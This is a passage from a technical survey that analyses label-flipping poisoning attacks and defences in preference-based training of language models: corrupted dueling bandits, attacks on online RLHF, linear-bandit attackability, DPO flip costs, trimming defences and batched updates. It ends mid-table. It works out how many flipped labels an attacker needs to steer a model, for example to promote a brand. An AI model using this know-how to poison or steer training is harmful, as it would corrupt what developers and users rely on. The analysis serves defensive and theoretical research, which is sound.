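A different defence works for large sets of responses. In *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, Di, He and Gu assume that d known features describe each response to a prompt and that the reward is a weighted sum of them. The learner has to estimate only the d weights. A false label does most damage if it concerns a combination of features that earlier comparisons have hardly tested, because little other evidence contradicts it. Their algorithm, RCDB, therefore gives each comparison a weight of

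$$\min\{1,\ \text{threshold} / \text{uncertainty}\},$$

where the uncertainty measures how poorly the earlier data determine the difference between the two responses. If the threshold shrinks in proportion to 1/C, then C flips together add a fixed amount to the learner's margin of error, whatever C is.

The cost of this caution is that honest labels about unfamiliar responses count for less too. The regret is at most of order

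$$\frac{d\sqrt T}{\kappa} + \frac{dC}{\kappa},$$

leaving out logarithms. Here κ is the smallest slope of the logistic curve over the reward differences that can occur. Di, He and Gu also prove a matching lower bound: no algorithm can improve on this rate for every link function with minimum slope κ.

Without the weights, corruption can cause much more regret. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026), which studies feedback from several sources of unequal quality, shows that for some problems a standard learner that counts all comparisons equally has regret of at least order C√T, up to a maximum of order T. With a million rounds and a corruption budget of 1,000, this bound reaches order T, while the corruption term for RCDB is of order 1,000d/κ.

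Comparisons are therefore not always easy to corrupt. If RCDB is set to tolerate √T flips, an attacker limited to order log T flips cannot make it choose a clearly inferior response in nearly every round, because its regret would then grow linearly and exceed its proven bound. RUCB is vulnerable to such an attack because it stops choosing an arm after a short losing record. The number of flips RCDB tolerates still shrinks as a share of all labels, from 0.1% of a million to 0.01% of a hundred million.

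RCDB must be given C, or a tolerance at least as large as C. If C exceeds the tolerance, the guarantee no longer holds and the regret may be linear. Setting the tolerance very high doesn't solve the problem. Di, He and Gu cite a 2022 proof that no algorithm can have both near-optimal regret on clean data and sublinear regret once the number of flips reaches the order of √T. That proof assumes the attacker acts after seeing the learner's choice. Earlier dueling algorithms could adapt to an unknown C, but their adversary had to corrupt the outcomes before the learner chose a pair.

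The factor 1/κ can also be very large. If the norm of the weights is at most B, rewards can differ by up to 2B, and 1/κ for the logistic curve is $2 + e^{2B} + e^{-2B}$, which is about 9.5 for B = 1 and 22,000 for B = 5. A refined version of the algorithm removes κ from the √T term, because a learner that is doing well mostly compares good responses with each other, where the curve is steep. The C term keeps the factor, because the attacker can wait for a comparison whose honest result is nearly certain and flip that result.

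### An attack on an online RLHF algorithm

Yang and colleagues' *Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF* contains the published theorem closest to this question. The paper's attack is the only one on online RLHF that they cited when they reviewed attacks on preference learning in their later work on robust DPO.

The victim is an agent that acts in episodes of H steps, each of which produces a trajectory τ. A hidden function r* gives each trajectory a reward between 0 and H, and comparisons between trajectories follow the Bradley–Terry model. Standard reinforcement learning algorithms need numerical rewards, so the Preference-to-Reward interface (P2R; Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) converts the comparisons into numbers.

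1. P2R runs a random policy once and keeps the resulting trajectory, $\tau_0$, as a baseline.
2. The reinforcement learning algorithm tries a trajectory τ and asks P2R for its reward. If P2R has scored τ before, it returns the stored score.
3. If not, P2R checks all the reward functions that still fit its data. If they agree, within a set tolerance, on how much better τ is than the baseline, P2R returns the answer from any one of them.
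4. If they disagree, people compare τ with the baseline m times. P2R converts the share of wins into a reward difference (73% means a lead of 1), stores it, and discards the reward functions that no longer fit.

The attacker wants the agent to learn a deterministic target policy, one that always takes the same action in the same situation. The attack makes the labels look as if they came from a different reward function:

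$$r^\dagger(\tau) = \begin{cases} r^*(\tau) & \text{if the target policy could produce } \tau,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

When people compare an on-target trajectory with the baseline, the attacker leaves the labels unchanged. For any other trajectory, the attacker replaces the labels with random ones in which the trajectory beats the baseline with probability $\sigma(-r^*(\tau_0))$, as a trajectory with zero reward would. The attacker therefore has to know the baseline's true reward.

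The baseline causes a further difficulty when the target policy could not produce it. The substitution should then lower its reward to zero as well, but the attacker cannot change the baseline's true reward in the comparisons that stay honest. Yang and colleagues therefore assume that such a baseline already has a true reward of exactly zero, the lowest any trajectory can have. They place no restriction on other baselines, but the assumption will often apply because the baseline comes from a random policy.

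Under these assumptions the target policy is optimal for the false reward, and the agent learns a policy whose false reward is within ε of the best. Yang and colleagues claim that the learned policy's distribution over trajectories is therefore within ε/H of the target's. Their proof doesn't hold in general, because it treats all on-target trajectories as if they had the maximum reward H. If their true reward is zero, then the false reward is zero everywhere, every policy is optimal, and the attack doesn't steer the agent toward the target. Replacing H with the lowest reward of any on-target trajectory fixes the proof. If that reward is a fifth of the maximum, the guarantee is five times weaker. Bandit attacks with bounded rewards have a similar weakness when the target is close to the worst possible arm.

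### Counting the informative questions

The attack's cost depends on how many trajectories P2R has to ask people about, and that number depends on the Eluder dimension, $d_R$, of the class of possible reward functions. A trajectory is ε-independent of the earlier ones in a sequence if two functions in the class can nearly agree on all the earlier ones (the square root of their summed squared differences is at most ε) and still differ by at least ε on the new one. The Eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which every trajectory is ε′-independent of those before it, for a single ε′ ≥ ε.

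Roughly, it is the length of the longest run of questions in which the earlier answers never settle the next one. If a class allows unrelated rewards for each of 600 items, the dimension is about 600, since knowing 599 of the rewards doesn't help predict the last. If the reward is a weighted sum of two known features, two well-chosen questions settle nearly everything, and the dimension is about 2, up to a logarithmic factor.

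P2R asks people about at most $d_R$ trajectories, m times each. The attacker cannot flip more labels than people provide, so

$$\text{attack cost} \;\le\; d_R\, m \;=\; \tilde O\!\left(\frac{d_R^2}{\varepsilon^2\kappa^2}\right),$$

where the tilde hides logarithms (and here also factors of the episode length H). The bound does not contain the number of episodes at all. Once P2R has narrowed down the reward function, it stops asking people, so the attacker has nothing more to do however long the agent continues.

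The total number of human labels is also limited to $d_R m$, so this bound is less favorable to the attacker than it looks next to a logarithmic one. Yang and colleagues have shown that the attack cost is small compared with the number of trajectories the agent tries. They have not shown that it is small compared with the number of labels, which is the comparison that matters here. The attacker intervenes every time people assess an off-target trajectory, and the theorem does not guarantee that these assessments are a small share of the comparisons.

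### The grid world

Yang and colleagues tested the attack on an agent that starts in the centre of an 11 × 11 grid and takes five steps per episode. Each step has a 0.1 probability of not going as intended. The average rewards are 0.8 for moving right, 0.7 for up, 0.5 for staying put, 0.3 for left and 0.2 for down. People compare single moves, and the baseline is a move down from the centre. The target policy is to move down everywhere. This is the worst of the five actions, but the baseline matches the target policy and the assumption about the baseline holds.

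The agent learned to move right without the attack and down with it. The number of moves whose labels the attacker had to alter grew more slowly than the number of moves the agent made, which is close to inevitable in this setup. The agent starts at the centre and takes five steps, so it can act in only 41 of the 121 cells. Each cell has four off-target actions, so P2R can send at most 164 different off-target moves to be compared, and it never sends the same one twice.

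The attack is much less impressive when measured by the share of labels flipped. Without the attack, a move right beats the baseline 65% of the time, and the attacker has to lower that to 45%. If all five actions are compared equally often, an attacker who flips as few labels as possible flips about 11% of all labels, and one who draws fresh random results flips about 41%. Neither share falls as the run gets longer.

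### The price of outvoting the attacker

A variant called R-P2R is the defence in the same paper. It assumes that the attacker can flip at most c of the m labels for any one trajectory, and that the learner knows c. R-P2R raises each trajectory's observed win rate slightly, by more if the rate is low, in case an attacker has pushed it down. It also requires

$$m = \max\left\{\frac{256\, d_R \ln(4d_R/\delta)}{\varepsilon_0^2\kappa^2},\ \frac{32\,c\sqrt{d_R}}{\kappa\,\varepsilon_0}\right\}$$

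comparisons per trajectory, where $\varepsilon_0$ is the tolerance for errors in the reward. The larger number of comparisons does all the work in the proof. The adjustment to the win rate appears there only as one more error that m must be large enough to absorb.

Yang and colleagues' parameters for the grid are $d_R$ = 605 (121 cells times five actions), δ = 0.01, $\varepsilon_0$ = 0.0025 and κ = 0.196. The numerator of the first expression is then 256 × 605 × 12.4, or 1.92 million, and the denominator is 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, which gives about 8 × 10¹² comparisons for a single move. One person making a comparison every second would need about 250,000 years for that move, and the agent might query 205 different moves.

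In the test of the defence, the attacker could flip about 5 million labels per move, or one label in 1.6 million. Flips at that rate change the estimated reward by about 0.000003, roughly 800 times less than the error that P2R already tolerates. R-P2R under attack chose the best action in 97.72% of 25 million moves, the same percentage as plain P2R without an attack. The attack would have had little effect on plain P2R either, but Yang and colleagues did not test this. With these parameters, the guarantee never covers more than one false label in 1.6 million, even for a larger budget, because the second expression makes m grow along with c.

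### What P2R has in common with language-model training

P2R resembles online RLHF in several ways. It learns from Bradley–Terry comparisons, which it collects during training on trajectories from the current policy, and the labels affect the policy through a learned reward function. The attacker sees which trajectory is being compared before deciding what to change. But the theorem relies on several things that language-model training lacks.

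- There is no KL penalty. The proof that the target is optimal assumes an agent that simply maximises reward.
- The reinforcement learning algorithm comes with a guarantee that it will find a near-optimal policy even if every reward is slightly wrong. The grid-world agent has such a guarantee because it can keep a table of states and actions. The theorem has no counterpart for a neural network trained by gradient steps, and doesn't bound the Eluder dimension of a neural reward model.
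- People compare the same trajectory with the same baseline m times, and P2R averages the results. Language-model developers usually spend their budget on new pairs, so a false label has few or no honest duplicates to outvote it.
- Every comparison uses one fixed baseline, where online RLHF and iterative DPO typically compare two responses from recent models.

The target policy is also unusually narrow. A language model's transitions are deterministic because each new token is added to the text so far, so a deterministic target policy produces exactly one response to each prompt. The attacker would have to treat every other response as worthless, including close paraphrases of the target. A real attacker would more likely want to promote a topic, a product or a style, and Yang and colleagues' theorem does not cover such targets.

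### One label per trajectory

In *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, Ni and Lai (2026) remove the repeated labels. Their agent completes one trajectory per episode, and a person compares it once with a fixed reference trajectory. An attacker who sees the honest label may flip it, up to C times over the whole run. As in RCDB, the reward is a weighted sum of d known features, and the learner gives less weight to comparisons in poorly tested directions. The learner sets each comparison's weight before the label arrives, so the attacker's choice to flip that label cannot affect the weight.

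Ni and Lai measure performance by the average reward over the worst share q of outcomes, because a good overall average can hide rare disasters. If the learner knows how the environment responds to its actions, the regret over T episodes is at most of order

$$\frac{d}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{T}{q}} + \frac{dC}{\kappa q},$$

again leaving out logarithms and smaller terms. If q is 1, the measure is the ordinary average, and the bound grows in the same way as RCDB's. If only the worst fifth of outcomes counts, the first term rises by a factor of 2.2 and the corruption term by a factor of 5. An attacker can do more damage here because false labels may affect precisely the trajectories that make up the bad tail. If the learner also has to discover how the environment behaves, the bound gains a further term, which doesn't depend on C as long as the attacker cannot corrupt those observations.

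All four defences need a limit on the attacker's budget, and three of them need a good deal more information about the problem.

| Defence | What the learner must know in advance | How the price grows with the budget |
|---|---|---|
| AA-RUCB | A limit C on all flips | Regret grows with C√(ln T), but only after exp(K⁴/α²) rounds |
| R-P2R | A limit c on flips per trajectory, the class of possible rewards and its Eluder dimension, and κ | Comparisons per trajectory grow with c√$d_R$/(κ$\varepsilon_0$) |
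| RCDB | C or a tolerance above it, the features, a limit on the size of their weights, and κ | Regret grows with dC/κ |
| Ni and Lai's algorithm | The number of episodes, a limit C on all flips, the features, a limit on the size of their weights, κ and q | Regret grows with dC/(κq) |

Ni and Lai's guarantee also assumes that the learner solves a planning problem exactly in every episode. They could meet that condition in their experiments because the environment was tiny. The agent chose among nine options, each leading to one of four outcomes with different probabilities. They set q to 0.2 and ran ten trials of 6,000 episodes for each of four attacks, with 20 flips per trial. With known transitions, the weighted learner's average regret was between 2,603 and 2,700, depending on the attack. A version that allowed for the same number of flips but weighted all labels equally had regret between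 5,367 and 5,505.

They also tested a learner that ignored the possibility of an attack and used ordinary margins of error. When the attacker could flip 80 labels (1.3%), the true reward fell outside that learner's margins in all ten trials. Yet its regret was sometimes lower than that of the protected learners, because its narrower margins led it to explore less. The protection is designed for the worst case, and over 6,000 episodes it can add more regret than the attack does.

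## Vast response spaces: what one flipped label does when responses share features

Jun and colleagues' guarantee for a million rounds holds only up to about 8,000 arms. If each of a language model's roughly $10^{470}$ possible responses were a separate arm, the bandit bounds would be meaningless, and neither the learner nor the attacker could make progress, because the learner could never try every arm even once. Training works because a label on one response also changes the probability of similar responses.

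Theorists usually model this with weighted features, as in RCDB. If ψ(x, y) is the list of d features of a response y to a prompt x, a log-linear policy gives that response the probability

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\psi(x,y)\cdot\theta}}{\sum_{y'} e^{\psi(x,y')\cdot\theta}},$$

where θ is the list of weights. Training adjusts only these d weights, however many responses there are, much as the bound on P2R depends on the Eluder dimension and not on the number of trajectories.

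Shared features let an attacker influence many responses with one flipped label, but they also let honest labels on other responses counteract it. Suppose one feature records whether a response recommends a certain brand. A label flipped in favour of such a response raises the feature's weight, which makes the model more likely to recommend the brand on every prompt, including unlabelled ones. But each honest label against a recommendation lowers the same weight, whereas in an ordinary bandit, honest feedback about one arm doesn't affect the learner's estimate of another.

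### When honest feedback puts a target out of reach

The second effect can defeat an attack completely. *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?* (Wang, Xu and Wang, 2021) studies a bandit in which an arm's average reward is the weighted sum of its features. The attacker sees each pull and can change the reward, as Alice can. The paper's example has three arms with two features each, and the true weights are (1, 1).

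| Arm | Features | True reward | Reward with weights (−2, 1) | Reward with weights (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | (1, 2) | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| C | (−1, 2) | 1 | 4 | 2 |

If the attack works, the learner pulls the target in nearly every round. The attacker's budget is too small to alter all those rewards, so the learner correctly estimates the target's reward as 1, which fixes the second weight at 1. The attacker can still distort the learner's estimate of the first weight. Lowering it to −2 makes B look worse than the target, which would be enough for the attack to succeed without C, but it also makes C look better. The estimated rewards of B and C always add up to 4, so at least one of them is 2 or more, and the learner goes back to that response.

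The general condition is that some false weights $\tilde\theta$ must satisfy

$$\tilde x\cdot\tilde\theta = \tilde x\cdot\theta^*, \qquad x_a\cdot\tilde\theta < \tilde x\cdot\tilde\theta \ \text{ for every other arm } a, \qquad \|\tilde\theta\| \le 1,$$

where $\tilde x$ is the target's feature list, $x_a$ is that of arm a, and $\theta^*$ is the true weights. The false weights have to give the target its true reward and every other arm a lower one. The last condition keeps the false rewards on the same scale as the true ones. (The example meets it if every feature and weight is divided by 10.) Wang and colleagues prove that if such weights exist, an attacker can take over any learner with sublinear regret at a sublinear cost. If they don't exist, LinUCB, the standard version of UCB for this setting, resists every attack of sublinear cost.

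In an ordinary bandit, each arm has its own feature, so an attacker who can report low enough rewards can lower each rival independently and reach any target. When arms share features, if we ignore the limit on scale, a target is unreachable exactly when some weighted average of its rivals' feature vectors is a multiple of the target's vector and has a reward at least as high as the target's. In the example, the average of B's and C's vectors is (0, 2), which is twice the target's vector and has a reward of 2.

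Log-linear language models have a similar restriction. If a response's features are the average of two other responses' features, its probability can never exceed one third, whatever labels the attacker supplies. An attacker may therefore be unable to force a model to give one exact response. Promoting a brand or a style is easier, because the attacker only has to raise a weight that many responses share.

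Even a reachable target can require larger total changes to the rewards than in an ordinary bandit. An attacker who knows the true weights has to change rewards only when LinUCB pulls another arm, which happens at most about √T times. An attacker who doesn't know them must first find out whether the target is reachable. Wang and colleagues' attack spends the first √T rounds making the target look best, so that the learner pulls it and the attacker sees its true reward. The total change to the rewards is at most of order $T^{3/4}$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that is about 32,000 for a million rounds and 5.6 million for a billion, though an attack that needs smaller changes may exist. Their simulations used 30 arms with ten features. They redrew each random environment until its target was reachable, so the results don't show how often targets are out of reach.

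### Why a flip pushes log-linear DPO by a fixed amount

In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Yang and colleagues work out what a single flip does to DPO with a log-linear policy. Let $v_i$ be the winner's features minus the loser's in comparison i, and let $p_i$ be the probability that the current model implies for the recorded winner. The gradient of the DPO loss for this pair is $-\beta(1-p_i)v_i$ with the honest label and $+\beta p_i v_i$ with the flipped one. The difference is

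$$\beta p_i v_i + \beta(1-p_i)v_i = \beta v_i,$$

which doesn't depend on θ. If the model already gives the honest winner a probability of 88%, the honest label pushes with a strength of 0.12 and the flipped label pushes the other way with a strength of 0.88. If the model is undecided, both strengths are 0.5. The total change is 1 in either case.

The attacker can therefore calculate the effect of every possible flip before training starts. Training ends at the attacker's chosen weights $\theta^\dagger$ if the total gradient there is zero, so the attacker needs a set of flips F with

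$$g^\dagger + \beta\sum_{i\in F} v_i = 0,$$

where $g^\dagger$ is the gradient of the honest loss at $\theta^\dagger$. (Yang and colleagues add a small penalty on the weights, which ensures that the loss has only one minimum.) The attacker has a fixed list of vectors and wants the smallest subset that adds up to a given total. Finding it is NP-hard in general, and there may be no such subset, because the attacker can only relabel pairs that are already in the dataset.

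If every feature list has norm at most 1, no $v_i$ has norm greater than 2, so the attacker needs at least $\|g^\dagger\|/(2\beta)$ flips. The honest loss is a sum over all comparisons, so for a fixed target and a fixed mix of comparisons, $\|g^\dagger\|$ grows in proportion to the dataset. The number of flips must therefore grow linearly with the dataset, whereas the corruption needed in the bandit attacks grows only logarithmically.

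Suppose 1,000 comparisons each pair a response that recommends the brand with an otherwise identical one that doesn't, and honest labellers prefer the recommendation in 200 of them. Without the penalty, the fitted model reproduces the share of wins in the data. An attacker who wants the model to prefer the recommendation 60% of the time therefore has to flip 400 labels, or 400,000 if there are a million such comparisons. A bandit attacker avoids this proportional growth because the learner stops pulling the rival arms and so stops collecting honest evidence in their favour, whereas a fixed dataset already contains all the honest evidence.

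Rare features are an exception. If only 20 comparisons in a million involve the brand, and the recommendation wins four of them under honest labels, eight flips are enough to make it win most of them. The number of flips needed depends on how many honest labels bear on the attacker's target, and those labels may be a tiny share of the dataset.

### How much overlap between comparisons matters

Flips add up only as far as their vectors point the same way. Yang and colleagues measure the overlap by the coherence μ, the largest absolute correlation between any two of the vectors, ignoring their lengths. If B is the length of the longest push from a single flip, K flips can shift the gradient by at most

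$$B\sqrt{K+\mu K(K-1)}.$$

For 100 flips, this limit is 10B if the vectors are all at right angles and 100B if they coincide. In a random sample of 401 comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, μ was 0.807, which gives a limit of 90B. In a sample that Yang and colleagues selected for low overlap, μ was 0.263, which gives a limit of 52B. No attack with K flips can reach a target that requires a larger shift than the limit.

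Overlap also makes it harder to identify which labels to flip. Yang and colleagues tested a greedy method that repeatedly chooses the label whose vector best matches the shift still needed. Its guarantee covers attacks of only one flip in the random sample and two in the low-overlap sample. In practice it found more of the right labels than the guarantee covers, and it did better on the low-overlap sample. A second method treats the choice as a search for a short vector in a lattice, but it is slow, and Yang and colleagues used it on this dataset only for samples of 50 comparisons.

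These experiments are a limited test of the threat. For each trial, Yang and colleagues chose seven labels out of 50, or ten out of 401, and defined the target as whatever flipping those labels would produce, so there was always a solution for the methods to find. In one trial with 50 comparisons, both methods found all seven labels, and retraining moved the policy 0.224 from the clean one, measured as a sum of absolute differences in probability. In other trials, the attacked policy ended about 0.012 from the target. This is weak evidence of success, because the distance to the target changed little even when the lattice method missed most of the right labels.

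The exact result also depends on fixed features. In a neural network, a flip still changes the gradient by β times a difference between two gradients, but that difference changes as the network trains. An attacker can calculate these changes at the target weights and choose flips that cancel the gradient there, but training may converge to different weights. A reward model with fixed features and a linear output has the same property as log-linear DPO. However, the policy is then trained on the false rewards in a separate stage, which the result doesn't cover.

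### The fewest flips that reach a target

*Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) examines whether an attacker can get the same result with fewer flips. The attacker is an annotator who can choose the labels but cannot change the prompts or responses. The reward is a weighted sum of d features, fitted to N comparisons.

Fitting this reward model uses only d totals from the labels, one for each feature. Each total is the sum, over all comparisons, of the difference between the two responses in that feature multiplied by the labelled probability that the first response wins. Two sets of labels with the same totals produce the same reward model, so an attacker with one successful set can look for another that has the same totals and fewer flips. With a single feature, ten flips on pairs that differ by 1 have the same effect as 100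 flips on pairs that differ by 0.1. With many features, the search becomes a linear programme with d equations and N unknowns, which standard software can solve.

There is more room to save flips when the number of comparisons, N, is much larger than the number of features, d. In Kusaka and colleagues' synthetic data, savings appeared once there were about five comparisons per feature. They then applied their method to an existing attack that flips 5% of labels to make a model write longer responses, and trained Phi-3.5-mini (3,072 features), Llama-2-7b (4,096) and Llama-2-13b (5,120) with DPO.

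| Dataset | Comparisons | Comparisons per feature | Reduction in flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social-Reasoning-RLHF | 3,820, of which 80% for training | Under 1 | None |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 73,907 | 14 to 24 | 8% to 13% |
| HH-RLHF | 160,800 | 31 to 52 | 20% to 30% |

Part of the reduction in flips on HH-RLHF came from a weaker attack. For Phi-3.5-mini, the number of flips fell from about 8,040 to 5,600, but the attack lengthened responses by 27% instead of 55%. For Llama-2-7b, it lengthened them by 87% instead of 108%. The theory assumes fixed features and labels that can take fractional values, while the experiments trained the whole network on ordinary labels. Even the attack with the fewest flips changed about 3.5% of the dataset.

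For the same target reward, a fixed set of features that can represent more reward functions never reduces the number of label flips the attack needs, because the attacker has more totals to match. Training the features along with the reward could greatly reduce that number. In the worst case, the d equations collapse into one, and any set of flips that satisfies it makes the target reward one of the best fits to the labels. Kusaka and colleagues consider this too pessimistic for most purposes, since training could end at another equally good fit.

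### Discarding the comparisons with the most leverage

The length of $v_i$ doesn't depend on which response won, so a defender can also calculate how far each flip would push the model without knowing which labels are false. Yang and colleagues use this to design two defences for log-linear DPO in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*. Trim-K removes the K comparisons with the largest possible push, where K is an upper limit on the number of flips. Soft-Trim-K keeps those comparisons but gives them less weight.

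The error that remains has two parts. Removing comparisons changes the model even if every label is honest, and the attacker may have flipped labels that the defender kept. Let $s_{(j)}$ be the j-th largest possible push. For Trim-K, the average gradient differs from that of ordinary DPO on clean data by at most

$$\frac{K s_{(K+1)}+\sum_{j=1}^{K}s_{(j)}}{N}+\frac{K s_{(K+1)}}{N-K}.$$

The first fraction bounds the effect of removing data, and the second bounds the effect of the surviving flips. For undefended DPO, the same kind of calculation gives $\sum_{j=1}^{K} s_{(j)}/N$, which is never larger than the bound with trimming. The formula therefore doesn't prove that trimming helps in the worst case. Trimming may still help in practice, because removing the data often changes the gradient by much less than the bound.

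The benefit of trimming depended on the attack when Yang and colleagues trained on 160,000 comparisons from Stanford Human Preferences with 30% of the labels flipped. They measured each policy's KL divergence from one trained on clean data, using sets of 100 candidate responses. When the attacker flipped the comparisons with the largest pushes, which are the ones trimming targets, Trim-K reduced the divergence from 0.155 to 0.018 and Soft-Trim-K reduced it to 0.064. Against the greedy targeted attack, they added a penalty that keeps the weights near the reference model's. With the penalty alone, DPO's divergence was 0.130, and adding Trim-K reduced it only to 0.118.

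Setting K too low loses the guarantee, and setting it too high discards good data. With fewer flips than in these tests, the defence sometimes changed the model more than the attack did. A bandit-sized budget is far smaller still, and 300 flips in a million comparisons shift the average gradient of undefended DPO by at most 0.0006β. That can matter only for features that the comparisons rarely test, where there are few unflipped labels to keep the weight in place.

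### A label can reward only what the model writes

A few flipped labels can outvote the honest labels on a rare behaviour, but an attacker who controls only labels has to wait for the model to produce that behaviour. A bandit learner tries every arm at least once, so it always receives feedback on the attacker's target, whereas a language model may never produce the target.

Suppose a training round uses 20,000 prompts with two sampled responses each, and every response is equally likely to show a particular behaviour. The attacker can promote that behaviour directly only in pairs where just one response shows it.

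| Probability of the behaviour | Expected appearances in 40,000 responses | Expected pairs with exactly one appearance |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| One in 10,000 | 4 | 4 |
| 1% | 400 | 396 |
| 50% | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| 99% | 39,600 | 396 |

If one response in a million shows the behaviour, there is a 96% chance that it doesn't appear in the round, in which case even an attacker who controlled every label couldn't reward it directly. If 1% of responses show it, there are about 396 useful pairs. If honest labels favour the behaviour in 30% of those pairs and the attacker wants to raise that to 60%, the attacker must flip about 119 labels, or 0.6% of the round's total. An attacker who handles only one label in a hundred would see about four of these pairs. An attacker who can also choose the prompts may be able to make the behaviour much more common.

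Shared features offer a way around this limit. An attacker who wants the model to recommend an obscure brand could start by rewarding responses that recommend any brand, which may be common enough to appear in the data. If, for illustration, this made the target ten times as likely in each round, a behaviour that starts at one in a million would reach 1% after four rounds. Online training makes this possible because each round samples from the updated model, whereas an offline dataset is fixed. The size of the increase depends on the target sharing enough features with something the model already does.

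Pairs in which only one response shows the behaviour become rare again once the behaviour is common. When 99% of responses show it, both responses in nearly every pair do, and the label on such a pair can't directly favour or oppose it. This is the closest online RLHF comes to a dueling bandit that compares the target with itself, and it would let the attacker maintain the behaviour with few flips per round. But a behaviour that spreads gradually must first pass through the middle of the range, where up to half of all pairs produce an honest label about it.

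## Updates in a few large rounds instead of after every label

How long a spreading behaviour stays in that middle range depends on how often the model that writes the responses is updated. In published recipes for online preference training, the model answers about 20,000 prompts between updates, and an attacker has to deal with the honest labels on all of those answers.

### The size of a round

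Dong and colleagues train an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 60,000 prompts in three rounds of 20,000. In each round, a reward model picks the best and worst of 16 responses to every prompt, and DPO trains the model on all the comparisons so far, with a fixed reference model and β = 0.1. The first round of DPO takes about 300 gradient steps, but these don't change the responses already in the dataset. The updates that matter to an attacker are those that change which responses are compared next, and there are only two of these because the third update produces the finished model.

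Xiong and colleagues start one experiment with 25,000 comparisons and add 52,000 over three rounds. Their theoretical guarantee requires more rounds when the reward has more features, and for a model with thousands of features it would require far more than three.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent process with more rounds, which Meta used to train the chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta went through 15 versions between January 2024 and September 2025, about one every six weeks. In each cycle, it collected new comparisons from trained annotators and reactions from users, retrained the reward models, and then updated the chat model with supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning.

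In the first two recipes, a fixed reward model labels every round, so an attacker who corrupted that model's training data cannot adapt later. An adaptive attack needs a loop like Meta's, in which people keep labelling. The calculations below are for such a loop.

### 60,000 labels, one at a time or in thirds

Suppose the dueling bandit RUCB has two arms, and the target honestly wins 30% of its duels with the rival. With the same settings as before (α = 1, δ = 0.005) and a horizon of 60,000, an attacker who wants the rival to drop out after N duels needs about

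$$0.2N + 4.9\sqrt{N}$$

flips. The first term brings the target's record up from 30% to 50%. The second makes its lead large enough for RUCB to rule the rival out.

If RUCB updates after every label, the attacker can make the target win every duel, and RUCB drops the rival after 98 duels and 69 flips. If RUCB can change its choices only after 20,000 labels, it duels the same pair 20,000 times regardless of the early results. The target then needs to win only 53.5% of the duels, but that takes 4,700 flips, about 68 times as many.

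The attacker can't save flips by waiting for the second round, because if it doesn't interfere, the target loses about 14,000 of the first 20,000 duels and RUCB rules it out.

With M equal batches, the first batch contains T/M labels, and the attacker has to flip at least 0.2T/M of them. For a fixed M, this minimum grows linearly with T. With three equal batches, a third of all duels involve the rival even if the attack works perfectly, so the attacker can't meet Alice's original standard, which requires the learner to pick the target in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

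### Batches that start small

The first batch doesn't have to be so long. *Batched bandit problems* (Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues, 2015) studies learners that can look at their results only a few times, as in clinical trials. The paper's learner tries both arms equally often in each batch and commits to one as soon as a statistical test separates them. If no test does so before the last batch, the learner picks the arm with the better average.

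With equal batches, their proven bound on this learner's regret is at least ΔT/M, where Δ is the gap between the arms. On the news site, with three batches of 20,000 visitors, the learner would show the worse article 10,000 times in the first batch and lose 1,000 clicks. In their simulations with five equal batches, longer runs stopped reducing the average regret per round beyond a certain length, because the first batch was always a fifth of the run.

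They also analyse two schedules that start with a short batch. In the geometric schedule, each batch ends at a fixed multiple of the previous endpoint. In the minimax schedule, which limits the regret for the least favourable gap, the first batch is longer and the later ones grow less steeply. For 60,000 labels and three batches, ignoring constants and logarithms, the geometric batches end at 39, 1,533 and 60,000, and the minimax batches at 537, 12,461 and 60,000. The table applies the flip formula to each schedule, with the second term adjusted for the longer horizon.

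| Schedule | Duels with the rival, 60,000 labels | Flips | Duels with the rival, 6 million labels | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update after every label | 98 | 69 | 125 | 88 |
| Three batches, geometric | 1,533 | 500 | 182 | 112 |
| Three batches, minimax | 537 | 222 | 7,468 | 1,976 |
| Three equal batches | 20,000 | 4,700 | 2,000,000 | 408,000 |

The values in the geometric row fall because the shorter run's first batch of 39 duels is too small for RUCB to rule out any arm, so the attack has to continue to the end of the second batch. In the longer run, the first batch of 182 duels is enough. For runs longer than that, the attack cost grows roughly with the length of the first batch, $T^{1/3}$.

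Gao, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem*, extend the theory to K arms. They show that even the best schedule of M batches has regret of order $K T^{1/M}$ when the gaps are a fixed size, ignoring logarithmic factors. For 60,000 labels, the factor $T^{1/M}$ is 39 with three batches, 9 with five and about 2 with fifteen. A learner needs on the order of log T / log log T batches to bring its regret back to nearly logarithmic. Choosing each batch's length after seeing the earlier results barely helps.

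Bandit designers want a short first batch because every pull of a bad arm lowers the total reward. Language-model developers mostly care about the finished model. A poor response that only a labeller sees does them no more harm than a good one, so they have little reason to start with a batch as small as 39 comparisons, and Dong and colleagues' rounds are all the same size. Meta has more reason to limit bad responses, because real users interact with its intermediate versions.

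The guarantee for the most general bandit attack also doesn't cover language-model training in a few large rounds. The attack by Ma and Zhou needs a total change to the losses that is sublinear in the number of steps, T, if the learner's regret is sublinear even when an adversary sets the losses. A learner with three batches can't meet that condition. An adversary could keep two arms equal except in the longest batch, where it makes one of them, chosen at random, better by 1. The learner finds out which arm was better only after the batch is over, so it loses at least T/6 on average.

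### The bill for a language model

RUCB stops duelling a rival arm once it has ruled that arm out, while a language model still produces the rival, but less often. Suppose half the starting model's responses show the behaviour the attacker wants. Honest labels favour the behaviour in 30% of the pairs where only one response shows it, and the attacker raises this to 60% in every round. Suppose training then raises the behaviour's share to 90% after the first round and 98% after the second. These shares are illustrative, and the example uses two sampled responses per prompt instead of the best and worst of 16.

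| Round of 20,000 labels | Responses showing the behaviour | Pairs where just one does | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10,000 | 3,000 |
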